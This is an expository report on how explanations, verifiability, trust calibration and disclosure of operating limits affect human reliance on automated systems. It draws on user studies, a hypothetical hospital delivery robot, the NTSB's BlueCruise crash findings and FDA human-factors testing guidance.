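In the paper's own figures, all four kinds of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as arguments for and against did, and even the summary made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

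Participants who saw two-sided arguments did accept wrong answers least often, which matters when accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. But each percentage for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point difference from the group with no explanation could easily be chance.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. People said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

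In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose directly measuring what they call error verifiability, the degree to which a justification helps a reader judge whether an answer is correct. They sort cases into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether readers had judged it correctly without the justification. The score is readers' average accuracy across the four groups, weighted equally. A reader who accepts every answer scores 50%, however accurate the model is.

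Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores. The researchers tracked one small model, Tulu 3.1, through training. After its developers trained it towards answers that people prefer, readers given a justification caught 60.2% of the school arithmetic errors they had missed without one, down from 71.7%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made all answers more fluent and removed the clumsy passages that had revealed errors.

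Most of the readers were language models, whose judgments agreed moderately with those of 19 students. The students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Rewording the justifications or adding phrases about confidence did not help either. Comparing a solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem did help, because contradictions between them exposed errors.

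The robot's engineers can do something similar without a language model. The message "Main corridor closed at fire door 3" is the same whether the door is shut or the robot has misread it. The message "Wall detected at fire door 3. Hospital map shows a door" appears only when the robot's reading conflicts with the map, so it warns users that the reading may be wrong.

### An answer that people can check

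Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people are tempted to accept the answer without reading. They tested this in five studies with 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot. It explained its answer by highlighting a path to the exit it had chosen.

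In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In large mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance. Following a coloured line is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. In other studies in the series, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were among the harder explanations to check because people had to map each word onto the maze.

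The design made success much easier because the AI's path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Anyone who followed the line would find the error. This guaranteed a difference between right and wrong explanations, so the experiment showed what happens when checking is easy, but few real systems have errors that are this easy to see.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory centred on whether an explanation lets people check the AI's answer. It compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which can take very long to find but only a moment to confirm. The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asks whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the team did not outperform both its members. In three more, the team outperformed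 both even though the explanation did not allow verification, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both.

The pattern is striking, but the two researchers themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Classifying a few borderline cases differently would weaken it. The theory also implies that many popular uses of explanations will not help people rely on a system appropriately. If a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and highlights "age" and "prior arrests", a judge cannot use the highlights to check whether the prediction is correct.

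Later experiments by Cohen and colleagues fit the theory in part. They gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each, with help from an AI that was right on six. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanations found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The overall difference among the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The two groups also saw answers from different models, so one model's mistakes may have been more tempting.

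The order reversed when 80 other students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Recovery was 47.5% with the language model's explanations, 35.0% with probabilities and 27.5% with the answer alone. The explanations also raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. Accuracy with explanations reached 72.5%, while no other group exceeded the AI's own 60%.

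Cohen and colleagues suggest that the reversal may have occurred because readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but have to translate the argument before comparing it with a pattern of shapes. The model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities also differed between the experiments. On the logic questions, the AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, which gave students little reason to doubt them. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

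Explanations can also show people similar past cases to compare with the current one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which people performed better when they saw such examples, but not when they saw which features had influenced the AI.

The earlier rule for takeovers shows what a cheap check is worth to the robot's operator. Without a check, taking over is worthwhile if $qL>c$, where $q$ is the chance that the route is wrong, $L$ the harm it would do and $c$ the cost of taking over. If a check costs $v$ and always gives the right answer, the operator checks every route and takes over only the wrong ones. This is worthwhile if

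$$v+qc<qL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad L>c+\frac{v}{q}.$$

Suppose taking over requires 60 seconds of attention and looking at the camera picture requires 6. Near glass doors, where $q$ is 0.4, the check lowers the threshold for intervening from errors that do more harm than 150 seconds of lost attention to those that do more harm than 75. In ordinary corridors, where $q$ is 0.05, the threshold falls from 20 minutes to 3. The check doesn't help if it takes as long as the takeover.

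### Acting on a doubt

Finding an error does not guarantee a better outcome. The students solved only 24.6% of the visual puzzles correctly without help, so many who rejected a wrong answer must have replaced it with another wrong one. An operator who spots the misread fire door also needs a button that puts the corridor back on the robot's map.

People also sometimes hold on to their own mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in 24 competitive matches with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. When the team and an agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence to choose between their answers was barely better than guessing. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful and helped teams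 abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

Coherent reasoning and a sound grasp of the question predicted that an agent was correct, but players were sometimes swayed by surface similarity and quotations instead. When one agent shared a team's mistake and the other was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were particularly prone to this error.

### Asking for a judgement first

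Making people commit to an answer before they see the system's is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. They form a view that the system's answer hasn't influenced, and any disagreement then marks a case that deserves a closer look.

An engineer can calculate how useful it is to know when an operator and a robot disagree. Suppose the operator looks at the camera picture and decides whether a door is open before seeing the robot's reading. The operator is right 85% of the time, and the operator's errors are unrelated to the robot's.

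| | Robot's accuracy overall | When they agree | When they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near glass doors | 60% | 89% | 21% |
| Ordinary corridors | 95% | 99% | 77% |

Near glass doors, the operator should usually overrule the robot when they disagree. In ordinary corridors, the robot is still right in 77% of disagreements, so an operator who defends an earlier answer will do harm. The figures also hold only if the same reflection doesn't mislead both the operator and the robot. If it does, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

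Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a well-known study in which forcing functions made people rely less on wrong predictions, but also less on right ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is, by itself, weak protection against the AI's mistakes. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetes, all of them answering first without the AI. In 203 cases, the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and in 94 of these the person gave up the right answer. Some participants also had to respond to questions from the AI that were meant to make them reflect. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy (p = .302), but with 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

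People are more likely to accept an AI answer that conflicts with their own when they were less sure beforehand. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students switched to the conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This is sensible only if more confident people are more often right.

The main drawback for the hospital would be the time required. At 120 stops an hour, a ten-second judgement about each stop would take 20 minutes of every hour. Asking only about urgent deliveries near glass doors would keep most of the benefit, because the robot errs most often there and its errors matter most when the cargo is urgent.

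### Explanations that respond to trust

A system could give reasons for its answer when a user's trust is low and reasons to doubt it when trust is high, instead of showing everyone the same explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

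The doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

The adaptive version gave reasons for the AI's answer when the user's trust was below 5 and reasons to doubt it when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1, this reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4% and over-reliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy at these extremes rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Showing the same kind of explanation every time generally helped less. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low, and it was untrue because the AI did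 no extra reasoning.

These are some of the best results for explanations in advice tasks, but the comparison is imperfect. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random but compared them at moments when their trust was high or low. The explanations could have changed who reached those moments, so the people being compared may have differed in other ways.

The method would be difficult to use outside an experiment. The software needs a measure of how much the person trusts it, and the researchers had to ask for a rating after every problem. When they tried to estimate trust from the interactions instead, the estimates had a correlation of at best about 0.5 with people's own ratings and were poor at detecting very high or low trust. An operator with ten robots can't fill in a rating after every stop, and seldom learns whether the route not taken would have been better.

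High trust can also be reasonable. If an operator rates their trust in the robot at 9 out of 10 in ordinary corridors, where it is right 95% of the time, adding doubts to its messages would make that trust less well calibrated. The software should respond to the gap between trust and accuracy in the current conditions, which is much harder to measure than trust alone. The experiment is still evidence against automatically shortening explanations as trust grows, because people with high trust were the ones who benefited from reasons to doubt.

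### When the system is already moving

In the advice experiments, people were given a question and a suggested answer to accept or reject. A robot's supervisor accepts an action by doing nothing, so an explanation they miss has the same effect as one that convinces them. The robot also keeps moving while the supervisor checks.

The transparency experiments described earlier are more similar to this work, but their results differ. More disclosure helped operators of the planning system IMPACT, who have some time to consider a plan before the vehicles carry it out. In the simulated car that failed without warning, no display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time.

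Differences in checking time could explain the conflicting results, but none of these experiments varied checking time alone. A useful test would give operators the same vehicles, errors and explanations, but 5 seconds to intervene in one condition and 60 in another. If explanations helped only at 60 seconds, engineers would know to focus on warning operators earlier.

The trivia tournament provides evidence about letting a system act alone, though it involved no vehicle. On some questions, an AI agent could answer for the whole team without the team's approval. A wrong answer could lose the team points and prevented it from trying again. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, much as an operator might take a robot off automatic control for a shift.

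Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout. Gor and colleagues estimate that teams captured 79% of the points that perfect muting would have gained. But 73% of their decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after the agent had lost points.

An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. The players got frequent, immediate feedback and used it well. A hospital operator gets far less feedback, because a bad detour may only show up as a late delivery on a ward the operator never visits. Showing the operator the errors each robot recently made near glass doors could therefore improve reliance more than another sentence of explanation would, and would take less time to read.

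### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations added afterwards to complex models cannot do what their supporters hope. In their view, a faithful explanation of a large neural network is too complicated for its users, and one they can understand leaves out or distorts what the network does, so users feel that they understand the system when they don't. They propose that experts should instead test and certify systems, as they do with medicines such as acetaminophen, which doctors used safely for decades without fully knowing how it works.

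The critique also cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that provided explanations. The explanations didn't prevent the drop, but they may not have caused it, since a biased AI can mislead people without explanations.

Part of the argument is true by definition, because Afroogh and colleagues limit it to opaque models and hold that a model with a completely faithful and intelligible explanation would no longer be opaque. The argument therefore does not fully apply to a design such as CW-Net, whose planner has to use the concepts on its display.

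An explanation can be useful without describing the network. Fok and Weld argued that when someone has to judge a single recommendation, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation is largely irrelevant, because what matters is whether the person can confirm the answer. A highlighted path through a maze, for example, lets someone check the solution without describing any computation. Similarly, a robot's operator can compare the message "Wall detected at fire door 3" with the camera picture in a few seconds without knowing how the vision network works. Faithfulness still matters to the engineers who have to repair the robot, and to the operator whenever the reason for a stop determines whether the robot will resume without help.

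Both sides want somebody to verify what the system does, but they differ over who should do it and when. Certification happens in advance and can establish that the robot is right 60% of the time near glass doors, but not whether a particular reading is one of the 40% that are wrong. An operator who has time to look can use the camera picture to check that reading.

The maze and logic experiments count against the claim that explanations can never improve reliance. But the critique is right about many explanations in current use, particularly fluent arguments for an answer that the reader cannot check. It also applies to some of the robot's messages. An operator who reads "Position known to within 3 metres" has nothing to compare it with and can only rely on the tests the hospital ran before the robot went into service.

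## Telling users where a system stops working well

An operator who can't check the robot's message has to rely on the hospital's test results, so somebody has to tell them where the robot did badly. This means telling them the robot's operating limits, the conditions outside which a system isn't designed to work reliably or isn't able to.

Explaining single actions can't replace telling users where the system stops working well, because those explanations only cover what the system has done. If the robot mistakes a glass door for open corridor, it keeps driving toward the door and there is no stop to explain. The operator sees it moving normally and won't look closer unless they already know that glass is a problem.

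### What a usable statement contains

A statement of a limit has to give the condition, how to recognise it, what the system will do and what the person must do. For the delivery robot, one might read:

| Part | Glass doors in low sun |
|---|---|
| Condition | On sunny afternoons, the robot often chooses badly near the glass doors in the west wing |
| How to recognise it | The camera shows a bright patch on the floor, and the planned route passes a glass door |
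| What the robot will do | Carry on at normal speed, without a message |
| What the operator must do | Steer by hand until the robot is past the doors |

The third row is easy to forget, but without it an operator may wait for a warning that never comes. "Performance may be reduced in bright light" gives only a vague description of the condition.

### Limits that a system can announce

A system can detect some of its own limits. Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. On approved highways, the driver may let go of the wheel. BlueCruise needs visible lane markings and checks for them continuously. When it drops out of hands-free mode, the car tells the driver to hold the wheel. On one trip in Texas in February 2024, this happened twice within about ten minutes, and both times the driver's hands were on the wheel within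 two seconds.

Minutes later, the same car hit a stationary vehicle at almost 75 mph, and investigators found no evidence of a warning. A car can't alert its driver that it has failed to recognise something.

A system can sometimes warn users that it has entered conditions where it is likely to fail. The Ford's cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Because a car measures its own speed, a dashboard symbol could have shown when that limit applied. But the symbol would have been lit for most of a highway journey, and drivers would probably have stopped noticing it. A warning is more likely to work for the hospital's glass doors, because they are on the map and the robot passes them only occasionally.

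### Two crashes with BlueCruise

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, examined the Texas crash together with one in Pennsylvania. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), is unusually useful to engineers because it covers the system's design, the owner's manual and the driver's eye movements together.

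A Ford Mustang Mach-E struck a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a San Antonio highway at 9:48 p.m., killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. The Fords were travelling at about 75 and 72 mph in hands-free mode, and investigators found no braking or evasive steering by either driver or either car.

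Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for vehicles that the sensors had never seen moving. The reason was false braking. Signs, overpasses and bridge supports can look like stopped vehicles to the sensors, and a car that brakes for a bridge at highway speed endangers the traffic behind it. The problem grows with speed because the car has to decide from further away. The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ at a steady deceleration $a$ is

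$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Braking gently at 3 m/s², a car needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph, but 187 metres from 75 mph. The sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object at the longer distance. Stopped vehicles are also far rarer than signs and bridges, so even with a low error rate, most of the braking can be false, as with the robot's false alarms about its position.

This trade-off is defensible, and Ford told investigators that its handling of false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry. But the owner's manual didn't mention the trade-off. The manual warned that the cruise control was "not a crash warning or avoidance system", which might lead a careful reader to count on the separate automatic emergency braking. According to the manual, that system could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, although its performance could fall at night.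 Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking of this generation to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark, so even a driver who had read the whole manual would not have known what the car would do.

Drivers can't infer this limit from the approved highways either. Engineers call the conditions a system is built for its operational design domain, and BlueCruise enforces part of its domain by allowing hands-free mode only on approved highways. Both crashes happened on approved roads in clear weather. An accurate list of places where a system works can therefore still omit the most important hazard in those places.

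### What the driver-monitoring camera missed

Ford relied on the driver to handle whatever the sensors missed, and on a camera to keep the driver watching the road. The camera, mounted on the steering column, triggered an alert when the driver had looked away for five seconds. Even a 0.2-second glance back at the road restarted the count.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road for a total of one second. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds.

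Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test. To earn top marks, a car must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and it may reset the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two full seconds. A car that met this standard would probably have detected this driver's inattention. That might not have changed what he did, though, since he had already received two alerts in those 30 seconds, the second eight seconds before impact.

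A camera image shows the Philadelphia driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel, though she seemed to be looking straight ahead. When investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone there, the software consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

### Would a fuller manual have prevented the crashes?

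The NTSB report does not show that a clearer rule about stopped vehicles would have prevented the crashes. It lists distraction as a cause of both, and a driver who isn't looking at the road can't apply such a rule, however clearly it is written. It also lists alcohol as a cause of the Philadelphia crash, estimating the driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the state's legal limit or more. She was also driving about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

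The NTSB attributes the distraction in both cases to over-reliance. It inferred this from the recorded glances, the earlier alerts and, in Philadelphia, the position of the phone, because it could not interview either driver. The inference is reasonable, but alcohol and a phone can distract people in ordinary cars too, so it is hard to tell how much of the Philadelphia driver's behaviour came from trusting BlueCruise.

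The report also concludes that lack of familiarity with the system's capabilities played no part in either crash. Its evidence doesn't fully support this. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he talked knowledgeably about BlueCruise after the crash. None of this shows that he knew about the 65 mph limit, which he could not have learned from the manual. Investigators couldn't establish how much experience the Philadelphia driver had.

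Knowing the limit might have made the San Antonio driver less willing to look away. Nobody has shown this, but a simulator study could test it by telling only half the drivers about the limit and comparing how long they look at the screen. Experience would weaken the warning's effect. The NTSB argues that drivers revise their mental models as they use a system, and after thousands of uneventful miles on straight, quiet roads, they come to believe it can cope.

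In its letters of April 2026, the NTSB made six new recommendations, and none asks for a fuller manual:

- The transport department should issue guidelines for partial automation, covering known limits, driver engagement and maximum speeds.
- The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, should require better driver monitoring, recording of automation data, and automatic crash reports to manufacturers (three recommendations).
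- Ford should make its monitoring count repeated short glances and distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it.
- Ford should require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise use, and set tighter speed tolerances.

According to ArcaMax, Ford replied that the functioning of emergency braking and the speed-limit feature had not been found to be a factor in either crash. Emergency braking was switched on in both cars. But the NTSB named Ford's poor integration of the speed-limit feature as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash, because BlueCruise could run without that feature.

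### Telling people about a model's limitations

A preregistered trial tested disclosure directly, though with a medical system that gives advice. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

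Beforehand, all five groups learned how the system worked. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw both kinds. The fifth group also saw both kinds, and it was the only one explicitly told about a limitation, which was that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's output a great deal.

The examples made almost no difference, whether they were confident or unconfident. The disclosure had an effect compared with no examples, but not a dependable one. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. On three of the measures, the two groups differed significantly in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, and on four they differed significantly in how well their estimates of its accuracy matched it. A questionnaire about trust in the system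 as a whole showed no effect after the researchers controlled for people's general readiness to trust AI and similar differences.

The paper concludes that the cases people saw mattered far more than what they had learned beforehand. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introduction added about 3%. Much of that gap may be an artefact of how calibration is measured. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, people whose AI was right 60% of the time would be overtrusting it by 10 points and people whose AI was right 80% of the time would be undertrusting it by 10, even though the AI's accuracy had not affected anyone's rating. In the raw trust ratings, where this can't happen, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

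Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were correct. The disclosure was also incomplete by the standard above, since it named a condition without showing people how to recognise an affected image or what to do about one. The trial is fair evidence that a general caution achieves little, but it didn't test whether a statement with all four parts would do better or whether people would act on it.

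### What drivers believe their cars can do

Drivers may feel well informed without knowing where their car's systems fail. The AAA Foundation (2026), a US road-safety charity, asked people to rate their own understanding of vehicle automation on a five-point scale, then analysed only the licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding. Checking whether those drivers were right would require questions about specific situations, such as what the car does when it comes up behind a stopped lorry at 70 mph.

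The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported a better-known survey of regular users in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). In that survey, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. None of these systems is self-driving. The figures are four years old, and the systems have changed since.

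A system's name can shape people's first impression of it. In an older IIHS study that InsideEVs described, people were given only the names of systems, not the manufacturers, and many thought the systems were more advanced than they were. But Super Cruise users were more complacent than Autopilot users, even though "Super Cruise" suggests a less capable system. What drivers do every day may matter more than the name, since Super Cruise lets them take their hands off the wheel while ProPILOT Assist expects them to hold it. The buyers of the three brands also differ, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

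Advertising can contradict a manual. At the NTSB's hearing, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy played a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, also reports that the vice chair criticized manufacturers for disclosing the difficulty with stationary objects only in manuals, which many people don't read from cover to cover. Nobody has shown that either driver saw the commercial, and the NTSB says only that marketing may contribute to misperceptions. Still, an engineer who writes a careful statement of limits should ask to see the advertisements, because far more people will see them than will read the statement.

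### What a driverless-car passenger can use

Passengers in a driverless car need a different statement, because they can't take over. The passenger studies described earlier tested messages about single events, such as a pedestrian ahead or a blocked drop-off point. These messages told people little about where the car stops working well. A live display of the road users the car has detected also won't show that heavy rain is about to end the trip.

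Before booking, a passenger would benefit from a plain warning that the car may not finish the journey in heavy rain. If heavy rain then starts, they need to know whether the car will pull over, how long the wait is likely to be, whether it is safe to get out and how to reach a person. A technical limit such as a sensor's 65 mph threshold would not help them, and should go to the company that runs the cars and the authority that approves them for the road.

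### When an update changes the limits

A software update can mislead experienced users even if it improves the system. Of 100 routes, the delivery robot originally got 12 of the 20 near glass doors right and 76 of the other 80. Suppose an update raises the glass-door figure to 19 of 20 but lowers the robot's score from 19 to 15 on 20 other routes that cross new dark flooring. An experienced operator, who steers correctly 85% of the time, keeps taking over near every glass door.

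| Per 100 routes | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices by the robot | 88 | 91 |
| Wrong choices the operator accepts | 4 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Right choices the operator refuses | 12 | 19 |
| Good routes from robot and operator together | 93 | 89 |

The robot now completes three more routes than before, but the robot and operator together complete four fewer. The hospital would now do better without the operator's help, because the operator's habits suit the earlier version of the robot. If the operator stops taking over near glass and starts taking over on dark floors, the team's total returns to 93.

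A release note that reads "Improved navigation near glass" would therefore leave out the dangerous change, which is the new need to take over on dark floors. The note should tell operators what to do differently: "You no longer need to take over at glass doors. From today, take over on dark floors." The hospital should update all ten robots together, between shifts, so that nobody has to remember which robot has which limits. It should also test the update with experienced operators, since new ones have no old habits to unlearn.

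Drivers will notice some changes without being told. The cars in both crashes ran BlueCruise 1.0, which worked whether or not emergency braking was on. According to ArcaMax, BlueCruise requires emergency braking to be on from version 1.4, so a driver who has turned it off will find out when they try to use the system. If Ford instead moved the 65 mph threshold, drivers would see nothing until they came up behind a stopped vehicle. Engineers should put their effort into announcing changes like the second one.

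An update can also protect users less than they would expect from its version number. Shepardson, who covered the hearing for Reuters, reports that Homendy said the fatal crashes would still have happened with the newer version.

### Inform, block or redesign

The NTSB regards warnings as the weakest remedy. It says that expecting drivers to weigh the limits of emergency braking while choosing a speed is "not an effective safety strategy". The evidence mostly supports this view. In one study the report cites, drivers whose systems required hands on the wheel triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, even though the requirement is very simple.

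Removing the limitation is the best remedy when engineers can do it. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, by day or night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the emergency brakes must come on, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. A car travelling at 75 mph, as in San Antonio, could comply and still hit the Honda hard. Better sensors will reduce this limitation but not eliminate it, and drivers may trust the improved cars more.

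Blocking use beyond a limit works only if the system can detect where the limit is. Ford does this well by restricting hands-free driving to approved highways, and the NTSB praises the restriction. A speed restriction would have helped in Philadelphia, where the NTSB concluded that at the posted 45 mph, the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. It would have helped less in San Antonio, where the limit was 70 mph and a car held to that speed would still have been going too fast for its cruise control to slow for the Honda.

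Ford could have capped BlueCruise at 65 mph to match what the cruise control could do. Drivers on a 70 mph road would then have had to go slower than the traffic or drive themselves. Homendy describes these systems as conveniences rather than safety enhancements, and if she is right, drivers would mostly have lost some comfort. Manufacturers who believe their systems prevent crashes would think the cap also reduced safety, and they should have to produce the evidence.

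Designers could also let drivers feel that the system is imperfect. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the car shared the steering with them and followed the center of the lane less precisely. This only works while the driver is holding the wheel, so it conflicts with the hands-free driving that Ford was selling.

The hospital can use all of these remedies because it controls the building. It can fit an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass that the depth camera misses. Until the sensor has passed its tests, the hospital can keep robots out of the west wing on sunny afternoons and accept slower deliveries. Neither measure covers a temporary glass screen that isn't on the map and wasn't included in the tests. The operator therefore still needs to know that the robot has trouble detecting glass and will keep driving without a warning message.

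## Fitting human-factors tests into development and approval

Operators can only learn that the robot has trouble with glass if somebody found this out before release, turned it into an instruction and watched operators follow it. The project plan needs to include this work, which relies on two kinds of user test. Developers run formative tests during design to find problems and change the design. They run summative tests on the finished design, with representative users, to show that the product is good enough to release.

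Medical device manufacturers have the most developed routine for fitting human-factors tests into development and approval. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers the work from the first analysis to the final test. The guidance is advisory, so manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. FDA revised it on 3 August 2026 but left its core expectations unchanged, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). The international counterpart is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020), which sets out how a manufacturer should analyse, specify, develop and evaluate a device's usability as it relates to safety.

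The delivery robot probably isn't a medical device, since it only carries things, but its engineers can copy the routine.

### From concept to service

| Stage | Human-factors work | What it hands on | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Watch operators, porters and nurses at work and break their jobs into tasks | A list of users, places and tasks | A new building, cargo or group of users |
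| Risk analysis | Predict the errors people could make at each task and the harm that could follow | The critical tasks, with a safeguard planned for each | An error that nobody predicted |
| Prototypes | Run formative tests and fix the problems they uncover | A nearly final design, with its training and instructions | A serious error in a later test |
| Integration | Try the robots with the real lifts, doors, network and staff | A frozen design that works in the building | A change to a connected system, such as the lifts |
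| Release | Run the summative test | Evidence for approval and a list of remaining risks | A change that affects a critical task |
| Service | Track errors, takeovers and complaints | Faults to fix and errors to add to the risk analysis | Nothing, because it never closes |

The risk analysis does most to shape the later tests. FDA suggests asking, for each step of a task, what the person has to perceive, work out and do. When the task is to send a porter to a robot that has lost its position, an operator who is on the phone may not hear the tone. Another may hear it but read "Ward 5" as the fifth floor. A third may read the message correctly but click on robot 6 instead of robot 7 because their symbols overlap.

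FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, regardless of how likely the error is. Risk analysts normally combine probability with severity, but FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. Sending a porter to a robot carrying an urgent antibiotic is therefore a critical task even if nobody knows how often operators get it wrong. Finding out why the linen is late is not a critical task, because a mistake would not cause serious harm.

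Formative tests can start with a mock-up of the map and five operators who think aloud as they use it. FDA allows the manufacturer's own employees to take part at this stage, but warns that they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. If a problem affects one operator in five, the chance that at least one of five participants encounters it is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. That isn't high, but the team can fix what it finds and test again with five new people. Three rounds of five are usually more useful than one round of 15, because the later rounds test the repairs. They can also uncover problems that earlier problems hid. For example, once the team fixes a tone that operators weren't hearing, it may find that they misread the message.

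If a team skips this work, its summative test may be the first to uncover a design fault. FDA then regards that test as formative, and the manufacturer needs another summative test after fixing the fault.

Engineers use integration trials to find problems that can't occur on a mock-up and that nobody working on the operator's map alone would discover. In the building, for example, the network may drop out beside the lifts and delay the lost-position message, which appears at once on the mock-up. The nurses' phones may also use the same tone as the map.

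### The summative test

The FDA expects participants who represent the real users to carry out every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions. For the hospital operator, these include ten robots, a ringing phone and perhaps two alarms at once.

The customary minimum is 15 people for each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that would affect how they use it. Operators, porters, nurses and maintenance staff would make four groups, or 60 people. The consultancy Research Collective says the August 2026 revision updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and deleted a sample report outline, but mentions no change to the minimum group size.

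This scheme leaves out visitors because the 2016 text defines a user as someone who operates or handles the device, and the visitor on crutches does neither. A robot that moves among the public can hurt people who never touch it, so the hospital should add visitors as a fifth group.

The test differs from a formative one in several ways. Participants don't think aloud, because they wouldn't at work. They may consult the manual if they would have it in real use, but nobody tells them to. They get the same training as real users, and the test takes place an hour to a day or more later, to allow for forgetting. The manufacturer's employees can't take part unless only employees will ever do the job, as with some service engineers.

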